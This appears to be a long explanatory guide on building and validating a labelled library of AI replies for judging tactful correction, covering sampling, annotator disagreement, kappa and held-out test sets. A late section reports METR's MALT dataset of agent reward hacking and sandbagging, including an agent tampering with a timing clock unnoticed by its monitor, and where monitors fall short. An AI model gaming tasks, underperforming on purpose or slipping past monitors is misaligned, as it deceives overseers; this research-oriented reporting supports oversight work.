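| Output | "One change before this goes on a slide: the seasons come from the tilt of the Earth's axis. The Earth is actually nearest the Sun in January. Here is a version built around the tilt." | "One change before this goes on a slide: as most children know, the seasons come from the tilt of the Earth's axis. The Earth is actually nearest the Sun in January. Here is a version built around the tilt." | "Doubling sales is a great hook! I tightened the opening and fixed two commas." |
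| Context | Adult preparing a school talk | The same | Job applicant, sending the letter today |
| Label | Clear success | Near-miss | Clear failure |
| Reason | Names the error at once, gives the right cause, supplies a usable slide | "As most children know" belittles the user; the rest is fine | Praises a false claim and leaves it in the letter |
| Judge | Judge 4, former teacher | Judge 4 | Judge 7, recruiter |
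| Origin | Elicited with a planted mistake | Written by hand from the clear success | Found in use, random draw |
| Date | 4 May 2026 | 11 May 2026 | 2 June 2026 |
| Model | Version A | None (a person edited version A's reply) | Version A |

Without the input, nobody can tell whether a reply corrected anything, because "Here is your slide" is a good answer if the request was accurate. In a long conversation, the input has to include the earlier messages. hamel.dev recommends keeping the full record of a session, including any documents the system looked up. If the library keeps only a summary of the output, a later judge has to trust the old verdict. Without the context, "Wrong. It's the tilt." looks curt even if a teacher marking a quiz asked for one-line verdicts. *Autorubric* tests judge models on a similar problem by giving them advice that is correct but meant for another country's law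 or another climate.

An entry without a label is only a transcript. An entry with a label but no reason is still useful for testing a measure, but it is little help in writing criteria because it doesn't show the judge's reasoning. Records in preference datasets have the same limitation. The reason should describe what is wrong for the user. hamel.dev advises reviewers to note faults even when the model isn't to blame, and not to work out causes at this stage.

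If the judge's name is missing, nobody can ask what the judge meant or notice that one person's taste decided 80 labels. Without a date, the team can't tell whether a label was made before or after the judges changed their criteria. If the model is missing, the team can't tell whether a fault belongs to the current system or a retired one, or whether a judge model is grading its own writing. If the origin is missing, the team can't separate random draws from cases somebody went looking for when it later tries to estimate how common a failure is.

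### Found, elicited and written by hand

Cases found in use show how the system treats real people, and a random sample of them can be used to estimate how often something happens. But finding rare failures takes a lot of reading. If one correction in a hundred humiliates the user, the team will have to read about 2,000 corrections to find 20 that do. hamel.dev suggests starting with a random sample and moving on to queries designed to strain the system if the sample contains few problems.

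Eliciting cases is faster. Staff can put a false claim about medicine into 50 questions in an afternoon, and the replies are still the model's own. But the planted mistakes are limited to those staff think of, and each is usually a single false sentence, while a real user may spread a half-truth over a whole page. The share of bad replies in such a set also can't be used to estimate how common they are in real use.

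Many near-misses will be written by hand, because that is the surest way to get a reply that differs from a success in exactly one respect. It is also quick. For most of the tests that Gardner and colleagues edited, each example took one to three minutes. But people may write examples that no user would ever see. The messages in HateCheck average nine words, and Röttger and colleagues recommend it as a complement to tests on real messages. If staff write all the failures and the model writes all the successes, a classifier could also learn to tell the two styles apart and score very well without detecting tact.

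A language model can write some of the examples. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) includes a prompt for generating two short answers that show opposite attitudes, with as few words changed as possible. People should still label the examples. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) explains the danger of using one model to check the labels in a grammar test for another. If both models choose the same sentences, the check will tend to remove items that the tested model would have got wrong.

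### How much is missing

A team reading failures will find many new kinds at first and then fewer. In 1967 the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss described how qualitative researchers could sort material into categories as they collect it, choose further cases to fill the gaps, and leave a category alone once new material adds nothing to it. They called that point *theoretical saturation*, and Husain and Shankar recommend it as the stopping rule for reviewing AI conversations.

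Saturation is a reasonable guide to when to stop reading, but it doesn't measure what is missing. If one failure in ten still belonged to an unseen kind, a reader would see 20 failures in a row with nothing new about 12% of the time. A tired reader who files odd cases under familiar headings would see such a run more often.

The *Good-Turing estimate* turns the same idea into a number. Alan Turing devised it while breaking codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Let N be the number of failures collected and N₁ the number of kinds that occur exactly once. Then

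P(the next failure is of a new kind) ≈ N₁ / N

In the invented library, six of the 150 clear failures are the only example of their kind, so the estimate is 6/150, or 4%. This works because any of the 150 could have been the last to arrive. Only those six would then have been new to the team, because each of the others would have had a match already in the library.

If each new failure has a 4% chance of being a new kind, the next 50 have about an 87% chance of including at least one new kind. The 4% estimate is rough because it rests on six cases, and it depends on how finely the team divides failures. If "mocks the user's age" and "mocks the user's job" each occur once, merging them into "mocks the user" reduces the number of kinds seen only once from six to four and the estimate to 2.7%, though the replies are the same. The estimate also doesn't measure how bad an unseen kind would be.

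Sometimes the team is worried about a failure it has never seen. Suppose it draws 300 corrections at random from real use and none of them humiliates the user. If the true rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when p is about 1%, so the team can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. When n draws contain no cases and n is large, the upper limit is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*.

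A limit of 1% still allows 10,000 humiliated users in a million corrections. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean draws. The rule also holds only if readers recognise every failure they see. If they catch only 80% of cases, 300 clean draws give a limit of 1.25%.

Both calculations require random draws from the replies the team wants to know about, and most examples in a library weren't collected that way. Suppose the team first draws 50 failures at random, including six kinds that occur once. The Good-Turing estimate is 6/50, or 12%. Then someone worried about condescension searches the logs for phrases such as "most children" and adds 100 more failures, all of kinds that were already common. The estimate falls to 6/150, or 4%, even though the search only targeted a familiar kind of failure. Deliberately collecting unusual failures would raise the estimate, which would be just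 as misleading.

The rule of three fails in the same way. If the 300 corrections came from staff asking about school science, finding no humiliating reply among them sets no upper limit on how often users asking about their health or marriages would get one. Even 300 random draws can mislead if they come from only 30 people, because replies to the same person tend to be alike.

A new model invalidates both calculations, even if the sampling was perfect. The 300 clean replies came from the old model, and the new one might humiliate one user in twenty. It may also fail in ways the old model hardly ever did, as ChatGPT did when it began mentioning goblins much more often. The team can run the same 300 requests through the new model and read the replies, which makes the rule of three valid again as long as people still ask for similar things. The Good-Turing estimate requires a fresh random sample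 of the new model's failures. It therefore helps to keep a random sample separate from the rest of the library, label its origin, and replace it at each release.

### Many concepts fit the same cases

Any finite set of cases fits many different concepts, and this older objection applies even to a library with perfect sampling. Minsky and Papert give the example of Winston's program, which learned that a stack of three blocks is a column, and then that a stack of four is one too. It generalized to columns of any number of blocks, because its only class containing both three and four was "integer". With a concept of "small integer", it could have generalized more narrowly from the same scenes.

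An enormous number of concepts fit the library. Suppose a reply has only ten features, each present or absent, such as an apology, a joke or an opening "Wrong". There are then 1,024 possible combinations. Even if each of the 500 entries had a different combination, 524 would remain unjudged. Each of those could count as tactful or not, so the number of concepts that fit would be 2^524, which has 158 digits.

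By this count, near-misses have no advantage, because a judgment on any new combination halves the number of remaining concepts. They help only if one assumes something about the concept, for example that tact is a list of features that a reply must have or must avoid. One clear success then leaves 1,024 possible lists, since each of its ten features either matters or doesn't. A near-miss that differs in one feature proves that the feature matters, which rules out half of the lists. A failure that differs in five features proves only that at least one of the five matters, which rules out one list in 32. A teaching program from the University of Edinburgh applies this by keeping a narrow and a broad description of an arch and prompting for examples and near-misses until the two descriptions match.

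If tact is a family resemblance, no such list exists and the descriptions may never match. Near-misses can still rule out particular wrong ideas, as the curt reply does, but they can't show that the remaining idea is right. Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power", because nobody can label every possible variation on a case, and that ordinary tests have the same limit.

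Near-misses also test only the features that someone thought to vary. If all 500 entries come from conversations with adults, "tactful" and "tactful to adults" fit the library equally well. A correction that suits the person preparing the school talk might upset a nine-year-old who had made the same mistake. One entry with a child in the context field could reveal the difference, but someone has to think of writing it.

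## How the labels settle

Each of the three invented entries above has a single label, which makes the label look more final than it is. Judge 4 marked the reply containing "as most children know" as a near-miss on 11 May. A colleague might have passed it, and Judge 4 might label it differently by August. A label is a finding about an output, and it may turn out to be wrong. Judges often revise labels because they learn what they are looking for as they grade.

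### Criteria change during grading

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed this while testing EvalGen, their tool for helping developers write automatic checks for a language model's outputs. GPT-4 reads the developer's instructions to the model and proposes yes-or-no criteria, such as whether an output stays under a word limit, and the developer edits the list. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, some as code and some as prompts for a judge model, while the developer gives outputs a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. EvalGen treats these grades as a fixed standard. It keeps the checks that best match them, then shows how many bad outputs those checks caught and how many good ones they wrongly failed.

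Nine people who build products with language models tried EvalGen over video calls. They were the first nine suitable people to answer a post on Twitter. Each used the tool for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud, followed by a ten-minute interview. For the task, GPT-3.5 Turbo had to extract up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets and describe them. Six participants started from the suggested criteria, one wrote a criterion first, and two graded five to ten outputs before looking at any criteria.

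Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they graded. They wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two of them required the extracted names to be proper nouns and at first failed any output with an exception. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of the names be proper nouns. Another participant, unsure what to do about names taken from hashtags, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

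Shankar and colleagues named this *criteria drift* and described it as a catch-22, because people need criteria to grade outputs but work out those criteria by grading. Even people who graded first refined their criteria later. One participant twice failed an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades. In a library, this would produce consistent labels that no longer matched the judge's opinion, with no way for readers to detect the mismatch.

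Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, because participants were adapting them to what the model wrote, so new outputs could change them again. They compare this with courts, where new cases reopen questions about what a standard means. But the study can't show how long drift lasts. It was small and short, nearly everyone worked on the same task, and participants had to start again in EvalGen if they wanted to add a criterion after grading.

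### Better criteria or lower standards

Participants who relaxed "all proper nouns" to "most" may have realised that an occasional exception does no harm, or they may have got used to a mediocre model. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), a later study in which domain experts and lay users developed criteria, raises much the same question. Its participants also adapted and expanded their criteria after reading outputs, which supports the earlier finding. But the study leaves open how much of this was genuine drift and how much was a reaction to the particular outputs they saw. It treats such reactions as a greater concern when the participants are experts, because liking or disliking an output might displace a criterion that came from professional knowledge.

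The reason for changing a criterion can help the team decide whether the change is sound. "A reader can still use the list if one item is a common noun" may justify a change because it concerns what makes an output good, but the fact that the model hardly ever gets every item right is no reason to relabel anything. The team can also give the old and new criteria to someone who hasn't seen the recent outputs and ask which is better.

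If the new criterion is better, the early entries need judging again. Suppose that on 1 June the judges of tactful correction see a reply that puts a polite correction after three sentences of praise, and they decide that a correction the user could easily miss is a failure. Nobody applied that criterion in May, so some replies that passed then might now fail. The team could take 50 of the May entries, hide their labels, mix them with new ones and grade them all. If one label changes, the rest of the May entries can probably wait, but if ten change, the team should regrade every entry from May.

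The new labels should go beside the old ones, with their own dates and reasons. Otherwise, if the share of failures rises from 20% in May to 30% in June, nobody will know whether the system got worse or the judges got stricter.

### Why two judges disagree

Two judges can also disagree on the same day, and the remedy depends on why. One may have made a mistake, the entry may lack information they needed, or they may want different things from a correction.

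Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, looked for mistakes by having people check their own work. Four annotators read 500 pairs of short texts and decided whether the second text followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They could give more than one label, and wrote a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the reasons, without the writers' names, and judged whether each made sense. In one pair, the first text gave the price of newspaper preprints as 5 or 6 cents, and the second said they could cost as much as $5. One annotator had decided that the second followed from the first, apparently after misreading cents as dollars. In the second round, all four annotators rejected that reason, including the person who had written it.

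The annotators withdrew about 11% of their own reasons, and 188 of the 500 pairs had at least one label that lost the support of everyone who had given it. Removing those labels raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Keeping only the reasons that most of the other annotators accepted raised it to 0.69, but that rule removes disagreement by design. Mistaken labels are probably less common elsewhere, because the researchers chose pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Annotators may also have withdrawn some reasons because they changed their minds after reading other people's.

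Judges can correct slips by rereading their own labels and reasons after a few weeks, before anyone argues about them. This is fairly quick; the second round took each annotator about 15 hours, or less than two minutes per pair. Rereading only works if the library stores reasons, since a label alone gives a judge little to check.

When an entry gives too little context, two judges may disagree and each be right about the case they imagined. One may picture the curt reply going to an anxious parent, and the other to the teacher who wanted one-line verdicts. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) similarly found that people sometimes disagree about pairs of AI replies because the request leaves open what the user wants, and each reply answers a different reasonable reading. Missing context affects judge models too, and *RubricCraft* (2026) counts what a judge model is shown as a separate source of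 grading error. The remedy is to add the missing context and judge again. If nobody can recover it, the team can make two entries, one for the parent and one for the teacher, and label each.

Some disagreements remain after careful rereading with full context. *Diverging Preferences* found that people often differ over how long a reply should be, how to format it, and when and how a system should refuse a request. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two preference datasets that found disagreement in more than 30% of the examples. Annotation error alone explained fewer than a quarter of those cases, so a team that treats every disagreement about AI replies as a mistake will often be wrong.

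The judges should then compare their reasons, and may find that they are judging two different qualities. If one is protecting the user's feelings and the other is protecting the schoolchildren, they can record "respects the user" and "makes the error unmissable" separately in the library. If they still disagree about what counts as respectful, more discussion may only pressure one of them into giving in, so they should keep both judgments in the entry.

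The causes of disagreement can be hard to separate. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, notes that people from different groups may read an ambiguous text in systematically different ways. A teenager might take "Bold claim!" as friendly teasing, while a retired teacher might take it as contempt. Adding context might settle that entry, but the split still matters because people from both groups may read the system's replies.

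### When to keep a spread of judgments

Even a complete record of votes can fail to show whether the judges disagreed or all found the case borderline. Suppose ten judges label two replies as tactful or not, and both replies get five votes each way. Five judges are sure that the first reply is tactful, and five are sure that it isn't. All ten think either label would be reasonable for the second reply, and they pick one only because the form requires a choice. The team should look for a difference in values behind the first split, whereas the second suggests that its definition of tact doesn't settle the case.

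Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study cases in which a single judge finds more than one rating reasonable. They attribute this *rating indeterminacy* to missing context or an incomplete definition of the property. They also prove that we can't determine from the votes which ratings people found reasonable unless the form has an option for each combination, such as "Maybe" for when both "Yes" and "No" are defensible. Letting judges tick every rating that could reasonably apply also solves the problem.

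This matters when a team compares judge models with people, because the two may break ties differently. If a person and a model both think a comment could count as toxic or not, but the person tends to answer "No" and the model "Yes", the record will show a disagreement. Across 11 rating tasks and eight commercial language models, Guerdan and colleagues found that a judge model chosen by its agreement with single forced answers could perform as much as 30% worse than the one their own method chose.

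The size of the problem depends on how often people would have accepted both answers, which existing datasets rarely record. For one collection of online comments, the researchers had to assume what share of the people who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". With a share of 20% or less, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the best of five judge models. At 30%, Mistral Small was better. It matched people's decisions about whether to filter a comment 84% of the time, compared with 55% for Claude Sonnet 3.5. These models are now old, but the same missing information would make it hard to choose between current ones.

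A library should keep the spread of labels when judges still differ after checking for mistakes and adding context, and each side can give a reason that concerns the quality. The label field might read "6 success, 2 failure, 2 either", with the reasons below it. This lets the team decide later how to use the entry, which storing only "success" would not. A test meant to protect users from humiliation could count the entry as a failure because two judges did, while a test of typical replies could leave it out.

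A single label is enough when all judges agree once accidental errors are removed. Small panels exaggerate how divided people are. If 80% of all possible judges would pass a reply, a random panel of five will split three to two about a quarter of the time. In simulations, Guerdan and colleagues found that collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of judge model more than any other change they tested. One rating did as well as three if the form included the extra option, so a team with few judges should change the form first.

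### Cohen's kappa

Two judges who both pass nearly everything will agree most of the time without reading carefully. *Cohen's kappa*, which the American psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this by comparing the judges' agreement with the agreement expected by chance. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the chance agreement,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

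Suppose two judges label 100 replies, each calls 60 of them tactful, and they agree on 84. If each had handed out 60 "tactful" labels at random, both would have said "tactful" on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the replies and "not tactful" on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.52, and

κ = (0.84 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.32 / 0.48 ≈ 0.67

The judges reached two thirds of the agreement possible beyond chance. With only 100 replies, the 95% margin of error is about 0.15.

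Judges could reach a kappa of 0.67 even if they agreed on the near-misses no more often than chance. This could happen if the 100 replies contained 44 easy successes, 24 easy failures and 32 that someone wrote as near-misses, and the judges agreed on all the easy ones.

| Replies | Both say tactful | Both say not tactful | Judges disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 easy successes | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| 24 easy failures | 0 | 24 | 0 |
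| 32 intended near-misses | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| All 100 | 52 | 32 | 16 |

On the near-misses, each judge says "tactful" half the time and they agree half the time, so kappa is 0, which means their agreement is no better than chance. If those entries stay in the library as settled near-misses, the team will be comparing any measure it tests on them with noise, in the cases where the test should be most informative. The team should calculate kappa separately for the near-misses and read every disagreement.

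Kappa also depends on the mix of replies. If the judges still agree on 84 out of 100 replies but each calls 90 of them tactful, chance agreement rises to 0.82 and kappa falls to 0.11. The judges may be just as careful as before, so it can be misleading to compare kappa for a library full of failures with kappa for a random sample of ordinary replies. A high kappa also doesn't rule out a bias that the judges share.

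### Deciding by precedent

A team with some settled entries can decide new ones by comparison, as common-law courts do. Suppose a user asks the system to polish a eulogy that says the user's grandmother was born during the First World War, in 1921. The nearest settled entry is the cover letter that falsely claimed sales had doubled, where leaving the claim in place was a clear failure. Both users are about to present a false statement to other people, which is a reason to correct the eulogy too. But this user is grieving, which affects how to word the correction. The judges pass a reply that fixes the text and gently explains the change. They record which earlier entry they relied on and which difference mattered.

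After several such decisions, someone may propose a rule that responses should correct any factual error the user is about to present to others. Then a user asks for help with a short story in which a child explains that summer comes when the Earth is nearest the Sun. The rule would require a correction, but the judges agree that the child can be wrong, so they narrow the rule to statements presented as true. Once the judges have settled enough cases, the team can write a rubric, which is a set of such rules.

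In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed a four-step process for using precedent to guide AI systems. They tried it on requests for legal advice.

1. The researchers collected 33 "seed" cases, many of them from a legal advice forum on Reddit. In one, the owner of a popular mobile game sells users' data and asks what legal strategy to adopt.
2. In six online workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which kinds of reply would suit each case: a content warning, a refusal, a general answer, a specific answer or a follow-up question. They also explained which facts their choice depended on, such as whether any of the players were children.
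3. GPT-4 wrote new versions of the cases by varying those facts. One version of the game company's advertisers collect no data, another's collect it separately, and a third's share it with the company.
4. Members of the public would rate how appropriate and how harmful each reply was, and correct any nonsense in the generated cases.

The workshops produced 28 of these deciding facts, which the researchers call dimensions, according to a project poster by Feng and colleagues. The team had not yet collected the public ratings and was preparing a pilot. The preliminary results show that experts who have cases in front of them can say what their judgments depend on. They don't show that the public would agree with the experts, or that the cases would make a system behave better.

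The team had begun to recruit mental health and medical experts, and two of its members worked on how to apply past cases. Their method, in *Case Law Grounding* (2023), is to find past cases that may be relevant, choose the ones that count as precedents, and use those to reach a judgment. People can follow these steps with an interactive tool, or a language model can follow them when prompted.

### Precedents and principles

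The alternative is to start from stated principles. Anthropic's Constitutional AI trains a model on feedback from a language model that applies a written list of principles. A list is short enough for the public to read and dispute, and it covers cases unlike any that people have judged. Precedents are weak for such cases, and the *Case Repositories* poster lists requests distant from every existing case as an unsolved problem.

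Judges also need principles to decide which similarities matter. The eulogy resembles the cover letter because both contain a false claim, but it also resembles a condolence card because both are about a death, and nobody expects a condolence card to be fact-checked. The judges chose the first comparison because they already thought accuracy mattered in a eulogy. This is Beauchamp's objection to casuistry again. Later judges can also preserve an early mistake by following precedent for the sake of consistency.

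But people can accept the same principle and mean different things by it. All nine EvalGen participants had a criterion that ruled out hashtags. One meant that the model should ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted it to list Nike without the # symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the symbol and so matched only the second person's grades. One settled case about "#Nike" would have revealed the difference. Precedents also help when principles conflict. "Be honest" and "be kind" don't settle how to word the correction to the eulogy, but an earlier decision about a grieving user might.

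Feng and colleagues present cases as a complement to principles. They hope to reach what the philosopher John Rawls called *reflective equilibrium*, in which people adjust their principles and their judgments about cases until the two fit. For a library, this means that when a rule and an entry conflict, the team may need to revise either one. If a rule that has worked well contradicts one label, given once by one person, the team should judge that entry again. If it contradicts 20 entries that several judges labelled separately and still stand by, the team should change the rule.

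## Turning the library into a held-out test set

The team can use a library with settled labels to test a model or a measure. To test a model, the team sends it the requests stored in the entries and judges whether its new replies are tactful. To test a measure, such as a judge model, the team shows it the stored replies and checks whether its scores separate them as people's labels did. Both tests need a *held-out test set*, which is a set of entries reserved for testing that nobody used to build the model or measure. Otherwise, a good result might mean only that the model or measure has adapted to those entries.

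### Testing a model and testing a measure

A new model given the request for a slide about the seasons will write a reply that nobody has judged, so somebody has to read it, even though the stored reply shows what a good answer looked like. Testing a judge model is quicker because the reply and its label already exist, and the team only has to compare the label with the judge model's verdict.

Near-misses are more useful for testing measures than for testing models. The reply containing "as most children know" is a good test of a judge model, which may pass it because its tone is generally polite. But it adds nothing to a test of a model, because it has the same request as the clear success. If a test set has 200 entries, and 60 of them are near-misses edited from successes in the same set, it contains at most 140 different requests.

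When software grades a model's replies, a low score may be due to a faulty grader. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research. A researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", that some tasks were ambiguous, and that others were impossible to reproduce exactly. After Anthropic fixed the bugs and gave the model a less restrictive setup, the score rose to 95%.

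Graders can also be too generous. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compares a popular programming test's automatic grader with the judgment of people who maintain software projects. It warns that taking the test's scores at face value may lead people to overestimate how useful AI agents are. A team should therefore test a measure before using it to grade models, and have people grade the replies until then.

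### Splitting and sealing the library

The invented team splits its 500 entries into 300 working entries, which anyone building a measure can read, and 200 sealed ones.

1. Group related entries. A group contains all replies to one request, all edited versions of a reply, and all requests built on the same planted mistake. The good reply about the seasons, the curt one and the one about what most children know belong together.
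2. Shuffle the groups and assign each one whole to the working or the sealed part, aiming for the same mix of successes, near-misses and failures in both.
3. Compare the two parts by origin, judge and date, and shuffle again if they differ much. If nearly all the hand-written entries landed in one part, for example, the test would partly measure how well a judge model copes with a change in writing style.
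4. Give the sealed part to someone who isn't building the measure, and store it where nobody else can open it.
5. Log every use, with the date, the version tested, the result, and what the team changed afterwards.

| Part | Clear successes | Near-misses | Clear failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 120 | 90 | 90 | 300 |
| Sealed | 80 | 60 | 60 | 200 |

Grouping matters because a model that has learned one entry can also score higher on a reworded version of it. For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) wrote 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible answers and no clue to the right one. Singh then trained pairs of copies of two models, teaching each copy the answers to half of the tasks. Accuracy was 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points higher on tasks whose answers a copy had learned. The gap was still 3.2 to 10.3 points after Singh reworded the tasks, and 2.8 to 5.6 points after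 a change to their structure. Each copy saw every answer it learned 64 times during training, so the effect may differ in size for a judge model tuned on a few hundred replies. Near-copies on both sides of a split could still inflate the judge's score in the same way.

Keeping a success and its near-miss together also lets the team count how often a measure gets both right, as Gardner and colleagues did with contrast sets. But a measure tends to be right or wrong about a whole group, so 200 grouped entries carry less information than 200 unrelated ones. Even if the entries were unrelated, an agreement rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 5.5 points on all 200 sealed entries and 10 points on the 60 near-misses among them. Sealing more entries would narrow these margins but leave fewer to learn from.

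The team should correct doubtful labels before sealing them. Once a judge model has been run on the sealed entries, people will want to reread the ones where it disagreed with the label. Some of those labels will be wrong, and correcting them will raise the judge model's score. But the judge model will also have matched some wrong labels by making the same mistake, and nobody will be looking for those. If the team has to reopen labels later, it should mix in a random sample of entries where the judge model agreed with the label, and hide its verdicts from the people rereading them.

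Even after part of the library is sealed, a judge who helps to write a rubric may remember a sealed reply from labelling it and add a criterion to cover it. The team can reduce this risk by having people who judged few of the sealed entries write the rubric. The team also can't use the sealed part to discover kinds of failure that are missing from the whole library, a gap that the Good-Turing estimate addresses.

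### MALT, a library for testing monitors

METR released a large library of this kind, called MALT, in October 2025. METR had begun using language models as *monitors*, which read the record of an AI agent's work and flag behaviour that would make a test result misleading. It had no judged cases to show whether the monitors were reliable, so it built MALT. The main behaviours in it are *reward hacking*, which here means getting a good score by bypassing or ignoring a task's rules, and *sandbagging*, which means deliberately doing worse than one could. Both are unwanted qualities, and a monitor is a judge model for them.

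MALT contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. Only 103 are unprompted examples of reward hacking. METR found these mainly by searching for odd scores and telling keywords, then checked them by hand. Natural sandbagging was harder to find, so METR also produced 1,505 prompted transcripts by instructing a model to behave in ways that resemble it. People read another 1,014 transcripts and confirmed they were benign.

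Most of the collection, 8,229 runs, is only presumed benign. METR estimates that 6% of these labels are wrong, which would be about 490 runs, nearly five times the number of known reward hacks. A monitor that correctly flagged a mislabeled run would seem to have raised a false alarm. METR therefore tested its monitors only on runs that people had reviewed.

The best monitors reached an *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. AUROC is the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen run with the behaviour a higher score than a randomly chosen benign run, counting a tie as half. A monitor that guessed would get 0.5.

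To use a monitor, someone also has to decide which scores are high enough to investigate. METR estimated that its staff could handle a monitor that wrongly flagged about 5% of benign runs. At that rate, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. If an evaluation contained 1,000 benign runs and ten with reward hacking, the monitor would flag about 50 of the benign runs and nine of the reward-hacking runs, so only about one flag in seven would be correct.

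Some of the misses were obvious to a human reader. In one run, an agent tampered with the clock used to time its code. The monitor, a model called o4-mini, scored the run 0 out of 10 for cheating, and its stated reason was that the agent had not interfered with any timers.

METR's main results also leave out the runs most like near-misses. To test for reward hacking, METR compared runs that had the behaviour with entirely benign ones. When it added runs with other unwanted behaviour, the monitors performed worse because they tended to mistake sandbagging for reward hacking and vice versa. METR thinks more specific instructions might fix this.

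A classifier trained on MALT could also score well by recognising which model wrote a transcript, because all the prompted runs came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while 988 of the 1,014 reviewed benign runs came from Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The risk was lower for METR's monitors, which followed written instructions and weren't trained on the transcripts. METR also didn't refine those instructions by trial and error, so tuning is unlikely to have raised the monitors' scores much.

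METR considers a high score on MALT neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real risks. A monitor could score well and still miss them because the natural examples are few, not very varied, and include no severe sandbagging, while the prompted examples are often obvious and a capable agent might be subtler. Some sandbagging may also look just like honest work by a weaker model, and no monitor could identify it from one transcript. A monitor with a lower score might still catch real risks, because some of the labelled behaviour it missed, such as reasoning about features of the task, can be harmless.

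METR published 7,179 of the runs, covering 169 tasks that were already public. It held back the other 3,740, partly to keep the remaining tasks out of training data and partly to have a held-out set. METR divided the runs by task, so all attempts at a task are in the same set, as in the grouping step above. Someone could tune a monitor on the public runs, and METR could then test it on tasks not used for tuning.

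### Testing one model after another

Anthropic's January 2026 guide, which is mainly about testing models, recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks. That can be enough because early changes to a system often have large effects. On 40 tasks, an improvement from 20 passes to 32 is unlikely to be luck, but one from 36 to 37 could be a single lucky reply. More mature systems may need larger and harder sets.

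The guide also recommends including cases where the behaviour should not occur. When Anthropic built tests for web search in its chatbot, it included questions that needed a search, such as what the weather is, and questions that the model could answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. Testing only the first kind could have produced a model that searched for almost everything. If every request in the tact test contains a mistake, a model can score well by correcting everybody. The team should therefore add requests from users who are right, such as someone who wants a slide saying that the Earth is nearest the Sun in January.

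A model's replies to the same request also vary, so the test needs several replies per request. If a model corrects people tactfully 75% of the time, the chance of three tactful corrections in a row is about 42%. The team has to decide whether it cares about the average reply or about how often users get a bad one.

Once a model reliably passes a task, Anthropic suggests moving the task to a *regression suite*, a set of tests that the team keeps running to check that the model hasn't lost abilities. The model should pass nearly every task in the suite, so even a small drop in its pass rate deserves attention. The suite can't show further improvement, because that requires tasks the model still fails. For tactful correction, the suite should come from the 300 working entries, because running the sealed entries after every change would soon make them unreliable as a held-out test.

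### Wear from repeated use

A test set becomes less reliable as people keep using its scores to choose between versions. Suppose the team writes 20 sets of instructions for a judge model, and with each set the judge would agree with people on 80% of all replies. On 200 entries, the scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2.8 points. If the versions make unrelated errors, the best of the 20 will score about 85% on average. The team would choose that version, just as best-of-n chooses the highest-scoring reply, and report 85%, but on new replies it would still agree with people only 80% of the time.

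Real versions tend to make many of the same mistakes, so the damage is often smaller. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five image, signal and language tasks to compare choosing the best of 30 training settings on the test set with choosing it on separate data. On one image task, the two methods gave the same test score in 48% of runs, nearly always because they had picked the same settings. Choosing on the test set inflated scores, but usually by less than the normal variation between runs, and it hardly changed which models ranked highest. However, the settings were random, and nobody rewrote instructions after reading the errors.

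Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, studied a longer search. In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a classification program, and the researchers used the same 2,000 examples to decide which change to keep. With the worst of the methods they tested, 20.7% of the accepted changes brought no improvement on separate data. The final program still improved by about 6.7 points, and the reused examples overstated this gain by only about half a point. A team that reuses its sealed entries may therefore be right that its judge model has improved over a year but wrong about whether last week's change helped. With 200 entries instead of 2,000, chance differences would be about three times as large.

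How much wear each use causes depends on what the team learns from it. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, set out the reasoning. Suppose the person holding the sealed entries answers only yes or no to the question "Is this version better than the best so far?" Ten answers can form only 2^10 = 1,024 different sequences. However the team reacts to them, it can end up with at most 1,024 different measures. If M measures are possible and the test set has n independent random entries, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every one of those measures has a test score within ε of its true score, where

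ε = √( ln(2M/δ) / 2n )

For 200 entries and 95% confidence, ε is 9.6 points for a single measure fixed in advance and 16.3 points after ten yes-or-no answers. With 2,000 entries, ε after ten answers would be 5.2 points. The guarantee holds even if the team reacts to the answers in the worst possible way, so the error will usually be much smaller. Because ε depends on how many answers the team has had, nobody can calculate it without the log.

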